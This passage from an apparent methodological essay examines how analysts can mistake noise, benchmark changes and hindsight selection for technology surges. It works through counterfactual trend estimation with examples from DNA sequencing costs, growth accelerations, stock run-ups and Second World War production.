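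More frequent releases can also look like faster progress. If a developer's work doubles in performance every year and it releases one product a year, its latest product is on average six months behind its laboratory work. If it switches to a release every three months, the average delay falls to about six weeks. The frontier's yearly average then rises by about 1.4 doublings at the switch instead of one, before returning to the old rate. The total gain cannot exceed six months of progress, so this is a level shift, but it can look like a rate change if releases become more frequent several years in a row.

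Random test error adds to this, because a frontier series records only the highest scores, which tend to be lucky ones. If a test has a random error of 0.2 in natural logs, the best of four equally good products will score about 0.21 too high on average, and the best of 16 about 0.35 too high.

### Changes of index, test and averaging

SPEC has revised its tests several times, and Flamm's growth rates change along with them. Intel's desktop processors improved by about 58% a year on the integer tasks of the first set from 1995 to 2000, about 33% a year on the second set from the end of 2000, and 17% a year on the third from 2005 to 2016. On the second set, whose scores run to 2007, improvement slowed by less than a percentage point after 2004. The large drops therefore come where one set of tests replaces another. Part of the slowdown is surely real, since clock speeds stalled around 2004,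 but a break test on the joined series could not separate the real slowdown from the effect of changing the tasks.

A new definition can also change a series' past values. In 2012 Intel showed investors a cost per transistor whose decline slowed from about 30% a year for the generations introduced from 2004 to 2007 to 18% a year for the next two. In 2015 it showed yearly falls of 12–18% up to 2012 and a slightly faster 19% for the latest generation. Flamm suspects that Intel had replaced the transistor density of its actual chips with a theoretical one.

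Statistical offices change methods too. According to Byrne and colleagues, the Federal Reserve's microprocessor price series used the matched-model method up to 2006 and an early version of their hedonic index afterwards. An analyst who tested the series for a break in 2006 would be testing the change of method. The Bureau of Labor Statistics switched to a hedonic model for notebook processors in 2018, and it may change the variables in its desktop model every quarter. Productivity figures can be revised years later. The evidence on AI also mixes methods. METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete, has changed its task suite, and Epoch AI prepared its data in four different ways.

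Matching the levels of two versions in one year does not fix this, because their slopes may still differ. Byrne and colleagues used a single SPEC set within each pair of years to avoid comparing scores from different sets. Aizcorbe and colleagues joined their older price series to the Federal Reserve's after confirming that the two moved together during the several years in which they overlapped.

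Yearly averages can make a single jump look like two fast years. If performance jumps on 1 July, half of the jump appears in that year's change in the average and half in the next year's. Averaging also reduces the apparent noise in a random walk, because changes in its yearly averages have only two-thirds of the variance of December-to-December changes. Each of these changes also has a correlation of 0.25 with the one before. A test that ignores this correlation uses standard errors about 18% too small and finds breaks too easily.

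Annual data can also make a break hard to detect because too few points follow it. The index for all integrated circuits was annual and ended in 2004, so it had three yearly changes after a break in late 2001, while the microprocessor series had twelve quarterly ones.

### Checklist before testing

- Write down the quantity, the type of date and the products to include before looking at where the series bends.
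- For a price series, find the markup or the production cost, and a physical measure of the technology for the same years.
- List every change of index method, test, task set or data source, and distrust any break that falls close to one.
- Where two versions overlap, compare their slopes as well as their levels.
- For a frontier series, count the developers and releases in each year, then repeat the test on all products or on one result per developer per year.
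- If the data are yearly averages, repeat the test on single results or quarterly figures.

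## Choosing past surges without using hindsight

Chance alone produces stretches of unusually fast progress. An analyst who searches old charts for such stretches, hoping to find past surges to compare with AI's, will therefore find surges in technologies that never had one, and most of these surges will seem to have ended in a level shift.

### Fast stretches in a steady technology

Take a technology that improves at 0.40 a year in natural logs, with random-walk noise of 0.30 a year and no breaks of any kind. Over five years the yearly shocks partly cancel, so the average rate in a five-year window has a standard deviation of 0.30/√5, or 0.134. Twenty years of data contain four separate windows. The highest of four random draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected rate in the fastest window is

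0.40 + 1.03 × 0.134 = 0.54

This is about 35% above trend, a doubling time of 15 months instead of 21. With twenty windows, such as from five such technologies with 20 years of data each, the fastest is expected to be 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. That is a rate of 0.65, about 60% above trend, with a doubling time of 13 months.

Later shocks are independent of the ones that made the window fast, so the expected rate afterwards is 0.40 again (regression to the mean). The gain remains, because random-walk shocks are permanent. After the fastest of four windows, the technology is about twice as good as its old trend predicts, and after the fastest of twenty it is 3.5 times as good. On a chart this looks exactly like a surge that raised the level and then ended. An analyst who looked for a cause would probably find one, since most five-year periods contain a new research programme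 or a new competitor.

The size of the illusion depends on how large the noise is compared with the trend. The table applies the same calculation to three of the technologies for which Farmer and Lafond estimated both.

| Technology | Rate of progress | Yearly shock | Fastest of four windows | Fastest of twenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.40 | 0.30 | 35% above trend | 63% |
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 22% | 40% |
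| DRAM | 0.45 | 0.38 | 39% | 71% |
| Solar modules | 0.10 | 0.15 | 69% | 125% |

Solar modules improve slowly for their noise, so an ordinary lucky run can more than double their rate of progress for five years.

These figures are low for two reasons. First, an analyst can start the window in any year, which gives 16 overlapping windows in a 20-year record instead of four. The fastest of those would run between 35% and 59% above trend in the worked example. Second, good years tend to follow good years. With the correlation that best matches Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors, the fastest of four separate windows would run nearly 45% above trend. Significance tests help little unless the analyst accounts for the number of windows searched. With twenty windows and no real change, there is a 64% chance that at least one looks fast at the 5% level.

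Searching for accelerations rather than fast stretches produces a different illusion. Suppose the underlying trend is constant at 0.40 a year, but one five-year window is faster than the one before it by 0.20 a year. The best guess is that bad luck lowered the earlier rate to 0.30 and good luck raised the later one to 0.50. The expected rate in the next window is still 0.40, so progress seems to have sped up by 0.20 and then kept half of the extra speed. An analyst could easily report this as a partial but lasting rate change. Because the search method can determine the result, it is worth finding out how a collection of past surges was compiled before using it.

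### Famous cases, dates and lost records

Someone who asks colleagues for examples of past surges will get the famous ones, which in finance are mostly booms that ended badly. Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018) point out in *Bubbles for Fama* that historical accounts of stock-market bubbles are typically based on bubbles that burst, and leave out the many industries whose prices rose sharply and kept rising. American healthcare stocks more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, then gained over 65% a year on average for the next three years, but few people remember this as a bubble. In technology, Moore's law is famous because it lasted, while other investment booms are famous because they collapsed. A technology that sped up for four years and then went back to its old rate is less likely to have been written about.

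Dating a surge from the bends in the performance curve causes a separate problem, even if the list of technologies is fair. If the surge begins where the curve steepens and ends where it flattens, progress is by definition slower after the surge than during it. A lasting rate change has no second bend, so its surge never counts as finished, and looking only at finished surges will never reveal one, however many technologies are examined.

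Such dates also hide the gradual slowdown that the idea-production equation predicts once spending growth returns to normal. An analyst with the spending figures would see this slowdown, but one with only the performance curve would probably date the end of the surge later and so see a quicker return to the old rate.

Records can also stop because a technology disappointed, which makes lasting rate changes look more common than they were. Suppose four of ten surges led to lasting rate changes. If companies lose interest in three of the other six technologies and nobody keeps collecting their data, the surviving records show lasting rate changes in four of seven cases, or 57% instead of 40%. A series that stops for an unrelated reason, such as the publication of the book that contains it, leaves fewer cases but does not favour either outcome.

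### Selection rules in research on growth and finance

Economists have faced the same difficulty with national growth and share prices, and some have replaced hand-picked examples with written rules. Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik (2004), in *Growth Accelerations*, looked for sudden improvements in the growth of income per person. Their rule has three conditions:

- growth averages at least 3.5% a year over eight years;
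- that is at least two percentage points faster than in the previous eight;
- income ends up above its earlier peak, which excludes mere recoveries.

They applied this rule to 110 countries and to possible starting years from 1957 to 1992, and found 83 accelerations. The average acceleration added 4.7 percentage points to growth. A typical country had about a 25% chance of starting one in any given decade, so accelerations were much more common than you would guess from a list of famous economic miracles.

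Sixty-nine of these episodes had enough later data to track growth over the following ten years. Growth stayed above 2% a year in 37, fell to between 0 and 2% in 16, and turned negative in the other 16. Of the 47 episodes that began in countries growing by less than 2% a year, 25 were followed by growth above 2%. Some of this apparent evidence that lasting rate changes are common is the illusion described above, because the rule favours countries that have just had an unusually bad eight years. Many of those would have improved later even if the acceleration had no lasting effect.

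The rule depends on hindsight mainly because it requires fast growth to last eight years. In the year when growth picks up, nobody can know whether a country will qualify. A similar rule for technologies would exclude every surge whose effect faded within a few years, including most pull-forwards. Hausmann and colleagues call their thresholds defensible but arbitrary, and they report 125 episodes with a five-year requirement and 37 with a ten-year one.

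Hausmann and colleagues also let the data choose the starting date. When several neighbouring years qualified, they took the one where a bend in the trend fitted best. India shows how unstable such dates are. Hausmann and colleagues date its acceleration to 1982. The European finance forum SUERF points out in *A new approach for identifying growth accelerations* that the same rule detects no acceleration in India since the early 1990s, despite impressive growth, because growth never rose by two points for a full eight years. Pritchett and Summers (2014) use another method in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* and place accelerations in 1993 and 2002.

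Searching for the largest accelerations also picks up measurement errors. The largest of the 83 accelerations on the list is Haiti's in 1990, when growth rose from −2.3% to 12.7% a year. In the World Bank's data for the same years, growth fell from −1.4% to −5.0%. Hausmann and colleagues could check 56 episodes against the World Bank's data, and ten of them did not meet the rule for an acceleration there.

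In the main part of their study, Pritchett and Summers avoid choosing dates by dividing history into calendar decades and measuring how well a country's growth in one decade predicts its growth in the next. For up to 142 countries, the correlation between neighbouring decades ranges from 0.24 to 0.36. A country that grew three percentage points faster than average in one decade grew only 0.6 to 1.1 points faster in the next, and two decades later its advantage had almost disappeared. For China, continuing the growth rate of the 2000s gave a forecast of about $60 trillion for the size of its economy in 2033, while regression to the mean at the usual pace gave about $20 trillion.

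Using fixed decades keeps hindsight out of the choice of dates, but some remains in the choice of countries. Pritchett and Summers excluded countries with less than 25 years of data, which left out all the successor states of the Soviet Union. They also excluded Equatorial Guinea, partly because its growth was so often extreme.

The same study has a weaker result, based on 28 episodes with growth above 6% a year. Their median length was nine years, and the median growth rate afterwards was 2.1%, about the world average. But the study's method could not identify episodes shorter than eight years, and it ended an episode wherever the growth trend changed. Of the 21 episodes that had ended, 19 were followed by slower growth and two by faster growth. Seven were still going when the data stopped, so any lasting rate change among them had not yet been counted.

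The numerical values of the decade correlations do not carry over to technologies, because fast-growing countries tend to fall back towards a common average of about 2% a year, while technologies have no common rate. A technology that has had a lucky run should return to its own long-run rate.

Greenwood and colleagues tested whether a sharp rise in an industry's share prices predicts a crash, and they identified the rises using only information available at the time. For every American industry with at least ten listed firms, they recorded the first month in which its shares had returned at least 100% over two years, both in absolute terms and relative to the market. The shares also had to have gained at least 50% over five years, to exclude recoveries from earlier falls. They then followed each of these industries for two years and counted a fall of 40% or more from any point as a crash.

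The study found 40 such price run-ups between 1928 and 2012, of which 21 crashed. The crashed industries lost 42% on average over the next two years and the others gained 46%, so the average return overall was 0%. Anyone who studied only the famous crashes would have concluded that a doubling of prices predicts a large loss. An international sample of 107 run-ups in 31 countries gave similar results, with 53 crashes. The chance of a crash rose with the size of the run-up, from 20% after a 50% rise to 53% after 100% and 80% after 150%.

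Some hindsight remains here too, because Greenwood and colleagues chose the 100% threshold partly for capturing most of the episodes that historians had already called bubbles. They also sorted companies into industries with a scheme that dates from 1997. Some of the 40 cases belong to the same event, including four from the boom of the late 1920s and four from the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, so they grouped cases by calendar year when calculating uncertainty. In a study of technology surges in the 1990s, memory chips, processors and hard drives would overlap in the same way.

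### How Farmer and Lafond chose their technologies

The 53 cost records that Farmer and Lafond used are a good starting point for a list of technologies, since they come from many industries and nobody collected them to study surges. Most come from the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, whose compilers searched the literature and took what was available. This probably favours products that somebody had a reason to track. Of the 53 technologies, 39 are in the chemicals category, which includes metals, and only four are in computer hardware, the category closest to AI.

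The chemical series stop abruptly because they come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. That date is unrelated to how well any chemical was doing, so it introduces no obvious bias, but the aftermath of any investment surge in the late 1960s is missing.

The removal of 13 of the original 66 technologies matters more. Farmer and Lafond tested whether each cost had fallen on average over its whole record, and kept only those that passed at the 10% level. Besides nuclear electricity, the excluded series include crude oil, gasoline, gas pipelines and corn. Whether a technology passes depends on how much its cost fluctuates as well as how fast it falls. The costs of American corn and American milk both fell by about 0.02 a year, but corn was dropped because its yearly shocks were 0.17, compared with only 0.02 for milk. The remaining technologies therefore look somewhat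 more predictable than the full set.

The test also uses information from the end of each record, because Farmer and Lafond's forecasts from past dates cover only technologies that they already knew had improved. A forecaster at one of those dates would also have had to consider nuclear power. Farmer and Lafond repeated the analysis 10,000 times on random halves of the 53 technologies, and the growth of forecast errors kept the same shape. No small group of technologies therefore accounts for the result, but this check can't measure the effect of the 13 missing ones.

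This choice is reasonable for their question, since they wanted to forecast technologies that improve. They also state the criterion and list every technology they removed. A study of surges, however, has to include spending that brought no improvement, so it should start from all 66 technologies and look for spending data on each.

### A spending rule for technologies

An analyst can apply the real-time dating of Greenwood and colleagues to technology surges, using spending instead of results. For example, a surge could begin in the first year when average annual growth in inflation-adjusted spending over the past three years, measured in natural logs, is at least 0.20 higher than over the ten years before that. It could end when average growth over the past two years falls below the same threshold. Any choice of numbers would be arbitrary, but this rule uses no performance data and no information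 from later years. The analyst would fix the numbers in writing, then repeat the study with looser and stricter versions of the rule and report all the results.

The technologies should come from a list that was not compiled to study surges, such as a statistical office's product categories. The analyst then follows every surge for the same number of years after it ends and reports each one, including those where progress never sped up. Technologies whose data ran out stay in the count as unknown. In the earlier example of ten surges with three lost records, this would put the share of lasting rate changes between 40% and 70%, a wide range that contains the true value of 40%.

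A spending rule does not fully remove regression to the mean, because success attracts investors. Suppose investment in the technology from the worked example surges just after its fastest five years, when it has been improving at 0.54 a year. If the money has no effect, progress during the surge drops to 0.40 a year and the spending seems to have done harm. If the money speeds up progress by 35%, the rate stays at 0.54 and the spending seems to have done nothing. To limit this error, the analyst can compare the surge with the technology's whole earlier record, not just the years immediately before it.

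The greater practical obstacle is that few technologies have long records of both spending and performance. Companies rarely publish research budgets for single products, so data availability would again largely determine which technologies an analyst could study. The analyst should report how many technologies on the original list had usable spending data and check whether the others differ visibly, for example in industry or age.

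### What a few well-documented cases can support

Historians and engineers can reasonably object that such rules throw away understanding. A table of 40 surges shows how often progress slowed afterwards, but not why. Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel needed Intel's and Micron's accounts to separate falling profit margins from falling costs in the 1990s chip industry, and could not have done so with a broad collection of price records. Case studies also show which quantities a rule should measure. Greenwood and colleagues write that historians, particularly Charles Kindleberger, had already reached their broad conclusion that a bubble involves much more than rising prices, including innovation and a rush of new firms. Greenwood and colleagues showed that some of these features can be measured and help to predict crashes.

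The objection is right about mechanisms. A single well-documented surge can prove that an outcome is possible, or refute a claim that surges always end the same way. It can also test a theory's details, such as the speed of the slowdown that the idea-production equation predicts. These tests are most convincing when the researcher chooses cases by their spending paths before looking at the results, perhaps one where spending kept growing, one where it levelled off and one where it collapsed.

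Explanations written after the outcome is known deserve more suspicion. Pritchett and Summers recall that in the late 1980s many observers credited Japan's growth to its industrial policy and the close ties between its companies. A decade later, after growth had stalled, the prevailing opinion was nearly the opposite, though Japanese institutions had changed much less than the explanations had.

A handful of cases is also weak evidence of how often surges produce level shifts. If an analyst chooses five surges fairly and all five turn out to be level shifts, the share of level shifts among all surges could still be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. That lower limit would not hold if the five were chosen because they were famous or because their curves had two clear bends.

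## Estimating the trend there would have been without the surge

Analysts can't observe the trend a technology would have followed without a surge, so they have to estimate it. They can extend the technology's own earlier trend, use the path of technologies that had no surge, or model how spending and production drive progress and then run the model without the extra money. Each method relies on an assumption, and the choice of method can matter as much as the data. For the cost of DNA sequencing, one method yields a gain that has partly faded since the boom, while another yields a gain that has lasted.

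### Extending the earlier trend

The simplest counterfactual is that the old rate of progress would have continued. In a random-walk model, the estimate of that rate depends only on the first and last values before the surge. If the natural log of performance rose by 2.0 over five years, the estimated rate is 0.40 a year, whatever happened in between.

Farmer and Lafond worked out how far such a forecast is likely to miss. Suppose the record contains m yearly changes before the surge, the yearly shocks have a standard deviation of K, and the forecast reaches τ years ahead. Then

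expected squared error = K² · (τ + τ²/m)

The first term is the variance from new shocks, which grows by K² a year. The second comes from error in the estimated slope. The slope is an average of m noisy yearly changes, so its variance is K²/m, and extending it for τ years multiplies that variance by τ². The two terms are equal when the forecast extends as many years ahead as the record extends back. Beyond that, the second term is larger.

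The analyst must also estimate K from the same few changes, which makes large errors more common than a normal distribution implies. The errors instead follow Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. The band that should contain 95% of outcomes extends 2.78 standard errors either way with five earlier changes and 2.09 with twenty, compared with 1.96 if K were known exactly.

### How the formula did on 53 technologies

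Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with hindcasts. For each past year in the 53 cost records, they fitted the slope and the noise to the five yearly changes before it, then forecast every later year up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs. The errors grew with τ as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted.

The likely reason is that good years tend to follow good years. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by letting a fraction θ of each year's shock carry over into the next year's change. A θ of 0.63, which implies a correlation of 0.45 between neighbouring changes, matched the errors at nearly all horizons, and their tests strongly rejected a θ of zero. When they estimated θ separately for each technology, the average was only 0.25. They point out that such short records give poor estimates of θ. Another possible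 reason for the difference is that some of the 53 records contain structural breaks, which enlarge the forecast errors and so push the matched θ upwards. In that case the wider bands already allow for an occasional surge.

Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved as they lengthened the fitting period from 4 to 16 years, so the analyst should normally fit the trend to the whole record before the surge. Beyond about 11 years ahead, technologies tended to progress slightly more slowly than forecast. A long extrapolation may therefore set the counterfactual a little too high and make a real gain appear to fade.

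The tendency of faster technologies to be noisier was strong. The best straight-line fit was

K = 0.02 + 0.76 × yearly rate of progress

and it accounted for 87% of the variation in K. Farmer and Lafond know of no prior reason to expect this. They suggest that investment in technology may trade risk against return, or that faster improvement may amplify fluctuations. Either way, fast progress does not make a surge much easier to see. Doubling the rate adds more to a fast technology's performance, but the band around its old trend is wider by nearly the same proportion.

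### A surge that doubles the rate

For a technology improving at 0.40 a year, the fitted line gives a K of about 0.32. The table gives 95% bands for how far its performance could stray from the extended trend after five years without a surge. Each band is a factor by which performance could be above or below that trend.

| Yearly changes before the surge | Band with independent shocks | Band with correlated shocks (θ = 0.63) |
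|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17 | about 38 |
| 20 | 5.4 | 9.2 |
| 50 | 4.6 | 7.4 |

An investment surge that doubled the rate to 0.80 for five years would add 2.0 in natural logs, or a factor of 7.4. With only five years of earlier data, that is well within the range of chance variation. With twenty years and independent shocks, it falls outside the band, though random shocks during the surge would still keep the result inside it about one time in three. With correlated shocks, which fit the hindcasts better, the analyst would need about fifty years of earlier data, and of the 53 technologies only American milk has a record that long.

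The band also keeps widening after the surge. With twenty earlier years of data and independent shocks, it reaches 7.4 about a year and a half after the surge ends, and from then on the lead left by a level shift can't be distinguished from luck. A lasting rate change would stay visible because the gap grows by 0.40 every year. Extrapolation is therefore much better at confirming a lasting rate change than a level shift, and a lead that drops back inside the band may not have shrunk.

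### DNA sequencing costs since 2001

The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has tracked the cost of sequencing one human-sized genome at the centres it funds since 2001. The cost includes labour, materials, data processing and equipment spread over three years, but not the development of new technology. A table in Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand's *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions* gives the cost as $95.3 million in September 2001 and $525 in May 2022.

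From September 2001 to October 2007, the cost fell by 0.43 a year in natural logs, halving every 20 months. Over the next four years it fell by 1.71 a year, halving every five months, and reached $7,743. From October 2011 to May 2022 it fell by 0.25 a year, halving every 33 months.

The next table compares the actual cost with an extension of the first slope. The six yearly changes before the break give a K of 0.18, which sets the width of the bands.

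| Date | Actual cost | Cost on the 2001–2007 trend | Gap | Band, independent shocks | Band, correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2011 | $7,743 | $1.30 million | 168-fold | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| April 2015 | $4,211 | $293,000 | 70-fold | 6.7 | 12 |
| July 2015 | $1,363 | $264,000 | 194-fold | 7.1 | 13 |
| May 2022 | $525 | $14,400 | 27-fold | 27 | 75 |

By October 2011 the gap was far outside either band, so chance variation around the old trend cannot explain it. The gap then narrowed because progress since 2011 has been slower than before 2007. If both slopes continued, it would close about 19 years after May 2022. This looks like a pull-forward that is fading very slowly, and it could become a lasting slowdown if the cost stays on its recent slope after the gap closes.

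The gap narrowed unevenly, however. Between April and July 2015 the cost fell by two-thirds as Illumina's new HiSeq X Ten machine came into use. That quarter accounted for over 40% of the total fall in log cost from 2011 to 2022. An analyst working in late 2015 would have found a gap slightly larger than in 2011 and reported a level shift.

The old trend was also slowing before the break. Sequencing costs fell by 0.53 a year from September 2001 to October 2004, but by only 0.32 a year over the next three years. Extending the later slope to May 2022 gives a 133-fold gap, and extending the earlier one gives a six-fold gap. The slope over all six years falls between the two, and the record doesn't show whether the slowdown would have continued. The random-walk model treats the slowdown as noise, but it may have been the tail of an earlier surge. Wetterstrand and LoTempio report in *The NHGRI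 Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* that NHGRI's yearly sequencing budget rose from $23 million in 1996 to $199 million in 2002 and then declined. Under the idea-production equation, progress should slow gradually after such a rise, as it did. If the earlier surge explains the slowdown, extending the six-year slope would make the counterfactual too optimistic and the gap too small.

The analyst should estimate K only from years before the break. Farmer and Lafond's table lists DNA sequencing as improving at 0.84 a year with a K of 0.83, and those figures can only come from data that include the collapse in cost. With that K, the October 2011 band would be a factor of about 250, so even a 168-fold gap would look like an ordinary fluctuation.

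### Money or a new method

The extrapolation measures how much changed after October 2007 but does not explain why. NHGRI's figures up to that month come from Sanger sequencing, the method used in the Human Genome Project. From January 2008 they come from "second-generation" machines, which read huge numbers of short fragments in parallel. The break coincides exactly with this switch. It is sharp partly because the cost curve excluded the new machines until 2008, as Wetterstrand and LoTempio note, even though these machines began to lower costs in about 2006–2007.

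The sequencing budget at NHGRI's centres was about $123 million in 2008, with no jump that year. It was well below its 2002 peak and fell to about $110 million by 2011. Measured by spending at these centres, the surge ended years before the fastest progress began. These dates do not fit a simple story in which more money for sequencing made it cheaper.

Money may still have mattered by paying for the new method. According to NHGRI's *The Road to the $1000 Genome* (2010), the effort to bring the cost down to $1,000 began in 2004, when the institute awarded its first grants for advanced sequencing technology. The centres' budgets also leave out whatever the machines' makers invested. To separate the two explanations, an analyst would need, in addition to the cost series, yearly spending on developing the machines and a reason to think that the new method would have arrived at a different time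 without that spending.

The switch also changed what the institute was measuring. Short fragments are harder to assemble, so NHGRI assumes that a centre must read each position 30 times on average, compared with six times for Sanger sequencing. The cost of raw sequence therefore fell about 4,400-fold between October 2007 and October 2011, while the cost of a genome fell only 923-fold. The cost per genome is the better measure of what a researcher gets, but it depends on this assumption. The newer costs are also for genomes aligned to an existing reference genome, which is easier than assembling one from scratch.

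### Comparing with technologies that had no surge

Suppose a technology's rate of progress rises from 0.40 to 0.80 a year during an investment surge, while the rate for a similar technology without a surge rises from 0.30 to 0.40. Something that affected both, such as better computers or a strong economy, probably added 0.10 to each rate. The difference-in-differences method subtracts this shared change, which leaves an effect of 0.30 a year instead of 0.40. The two technologies may have different levels and rates, but the analyst has to assume that, without the surge, both rates would have changed by the same amount.

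Many analysts use a simpler version of the comparison that assumes equal slopes and attributes any change in the gap between two technologies to the surge. NHGRI's charts allow this for sequencing because they include a line showing how the cost would have fallen under Moore's law. That line was 1.7 times the actual cost of sequencing a genome in October 2007 and 149 times in May 2022. The ratio of the two implies an 89-fold effect, over three times the 27-fold gap from extending sequencing's own trend. The estimates differ because sequencing was already improving faster than Moore's law before 2007, at 0.43 a year against 0.35, so the equal-slopes assumption does not hold.

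Allowing for different slopes brings the estimate back to 27-fold, because the Moore's law line has a constant slope by definition, and subtracting a change of zero leaves the extrapolation unchanged. A comparison adds information only if it uses measured costs for a real technology exposed to the same outside influences.

Even real data can make the estimate worse, because the comparison technology has its own shocks. If two technologies are equally noisy and their shocks are unrelated, the difference between them has twice the variance of either. In the worked example with twenty earlier years, the band would widen from a factor of about 5 to about 11. The comparison reduces the noise only if the correlation between the two sets of shocks is above 0.5. Averaging many comparison technologies removes most of the noise they add, but does not reduce the noise from shocks to the technology being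 studied.

Instead of one comparison technology, the analyst can use a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of several, with weights chosen so that the average follows the surging technology as closely as possible before the surge. In Farmer and Lafond's data, DRAM costs fell by 0.45 a year and laser diode costs by 0.36, so a mix of 44% DRAM and 56% laser diodes would match a technology improving at 0.40. The method assumes that the mix would have kept matching the technology without the surge. A close match over a long record is fairly good evidence for that. With five yearly points and dozens of candidates, some mix will fit by luck, and a lucky fit can't be expected to last beyond the matching period.

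Fast-improving technologies have few others to be compared with. Only four of the 53 technologies improved faster than 0.40 a year: transistors, DRAM, hard drives and DNA sequencing. A weighted average can't improve faster than its fastest member, so any average that matches a technology above that rate must include at least one of these four. Three of them are computer hardware and took part in the same investment booms, so they are poor examples of technologies without a surge.

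Spillovers can also bias the estimate. If investment in processors leads to better equipment for memory makers, memory improves faster too, and subtracting its progress from that of processors makes the surge's effect look smaller than it was. If processor firms instead hire away memory makers' engineers, memory improves more slowly and the effect looks larger. Technologies similar enough to the surging one to share its shocks are also the most likely to share its engineers and suppliers, so a better match usually brings more spillover.

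Spillovers vary widely in size. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) reviews research that found strong spillovers between DRAM firms in different countries but only mild ones between shipyards. An analyst can repeat the comparison with more distant technologies to see whether the estimate changes. A change could be a sign of spillovers, but it could also mean that the distant technologies are bad matches.

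Investors may also back a technology because its engineers have just found a promising method, in which case it would have pulled away from the comparison group even without the extra funding. A close match between the technology and the group before the surge does not rule this out, because the method may not yet have affected the data.

### Modelling the inputs

The third kind of counterfactual starts from a relation between progress and its inputs, such as the idea-production equation or Wright's law. The analyst estimates the relation on data from before the surge, then calculates the path of progress from the spending or production she thinks there would have been without the surge. She usually estimates that spending or production by extending an earlier trend, so this method has all the problems of trend extension too. It also assumes that the relation is causal and stays the same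 during the surge.

A model that includes research funding can predict changes in slope. If funding had been about to level off anyway, the model would predict the coming slowdown that a straight extrapolation would miss.

DNA sequencing shows how far the results can differ from an extrapolation. Wetterstrand and LoTempio report that the cumulative output of NHGRI's centres grew from 16,200 million bases in September 2001 to 563,243 million in October 2007. Output doubled five times over that period, and each doubling cut the cost of a genome by about 40%. Applying that rate to the centres' later output gives a predicted cost of about $51,000 in October 2011 and $3,400 in May 2022. The actual cost was lower by a factor of 6.6 in 2011 and 6.5 in 2022. Measured against cumulative output, sequencing had a level shift that has lasted, though the same data showed a fading gain when measured against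 time.

This result depends heavily on how much experience the centres had at the start. The count seems to begin with the first cost reports in 2001, which would leave out most of the sequencing for the Human Genome Project. Assuming the centres had already produced 30 billion bases, equivalent to reading a human genome about ten times over, raises the cost reduction per doubling to about 50%. With that assumption, the gap disappears in October 2011, and by May 2022 sequencing costs 2.9 times more than predicted.

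A worse problem is that the centres produced more sequence because it had become cheaper. Between the last quarter of the old method and October 2011, their quarterly output rose about 3,450-fold, while their quarterly bill for producing it, calculated from the same figures, fell from about $12 million to about $9 million. Using output in the model as a cause of lower costs is therefore circular, because the fall in cost caused the rise in output.

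Lafond and colleagues describe this bias with a model by the economist William Nordhaus. Cost falls for two reasons, a time trend a that would operate anyway, and experience, with strength b. Demand grows by d a year for outside reasons and rises by ε% for every 1% fall in price. If production grows steadily, a regression of cost on cumulative production gives

apparent strength of learning = (a + b·d) / (a·ε + d)

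With a = 0.05, b = 0.2, d = 0.10 and ε = 1, the apparent strength is 0.47, more than twice the true value. Each doubling of output would seem to cut the cost by 28%, when learning cuts it by only 13%. If a buyer has a fixed budget, ε = 1 and d = 0, and the apparent strength is exactly 1 for any b, even without learning. The sequencing estimate that allowed for earlier output was 1.01, so it is not evidence of learning.

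### Military production in the Second World War

To avoid this bias, an analyst needs data on production that changed for reasons unrelated to cost. Lafond and colleagues found such a case in American military production during the Second World War. Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and the armed forces ordered what the fighting required. In 1942 the War Production Board dropped price from its criteria for placing contracts and put speed of delivery first.

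Wartime production also makes it possible to separate the effects of experience and time on cost. When production grows by a constant percentage, the logarithm of cumulative production is nearly a straight line in time, so a regression can't show whether costs fell because workers had built more units or because another year had passed. When production rises and then falls, cumulative production climbs steeply and then levels off. If costs keep falling at the old speed after the peak, something other than experience must be the cause.

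Ford began producing its M-20 armoured car in May 1943. Production peaked at 400 a month that September and had dropped sharply by the next spring. Labour hours per car kept falling throughout, along a nearly straight line when plotted against cumulative production on logarithmic scales. Costs therefore did not depend mainly on the monthly rate of production.

Lafond and colleagues assembled three sets of data. One has 152 monthly records of labour hours per unit for aircraft, ships and vehicles, including 23 from Ford's archives. Another gives an early and a late unit cost for 523 products, from a formerly classified handbook that they located in the National Archives. The third has monthly price indexes for contracts of the War Department and its branches from 1942 to 1945. For each they estimated

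monthly change in ln(cost) = −a − b · monthly change in ln(cumulative production)

| Data | Average fall in cost per month | Fall in cost per doubling of cumulative production | Time trend per month | Share of the fall due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours, 152 series | 6.6% | 14% | 2.2% | 33% |
| Unit costs, 523 products | 0.8% | 4% | 0.4% | 60% |
| Contract prices, War Department branches | 0.8% | 7% | 0.4% | 54% |

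These estimates attribute about half of the fall in costs to experience and half to the time trend. A counterfactual built on Wright's law alone would attribute the whole fall to production, about double its estimated contribution. A counterfactual that extended the wartime time trend and ignored production would miss about half of the fall.

The labour data support this split best, since their estimates barely changed when Lafond and colleagues allowed each product its own time trend. The contract data are much weaker. The effect of experience was no longer statistically significant once the regression included time, and it vanished when each branch had its own trend, though the estimates were uncertain enough that a real effect could still exist. Labour hours, however, are only part of the cost, and they may have fallen faster than total cost because factories were adding machinery.

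The experience counts include an estimate of what manufacturers had built before the war. For aircraft, Lafond and colleagues set it at 20% of wartime output, based on about 60,000 planes built before the war and 300,000 during it. Different assumptions raised the time trend's share, but plausible ones did not raise it above about 70%. The rough equality is therefore more robust than the sequencing estimate, where a modest change in the starting stock reversed the result.

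The time trend is also not the path costs would have followed in peacetime. Military research grew very fast during the war, and Lafond and colleagues had no monthly data on it by product. They expect that omitting it inflated both estimates, although much of the research aimed at better weapons, not necessarily cheaper ones. Some of the time trend may therefore be an effect of the war, through research or through methods that spread between factories. Lafond and colleagues tested for such spreading by adding total war production to the regressions and found no consistent effect. The surge reached nearly every manufacturer at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison.

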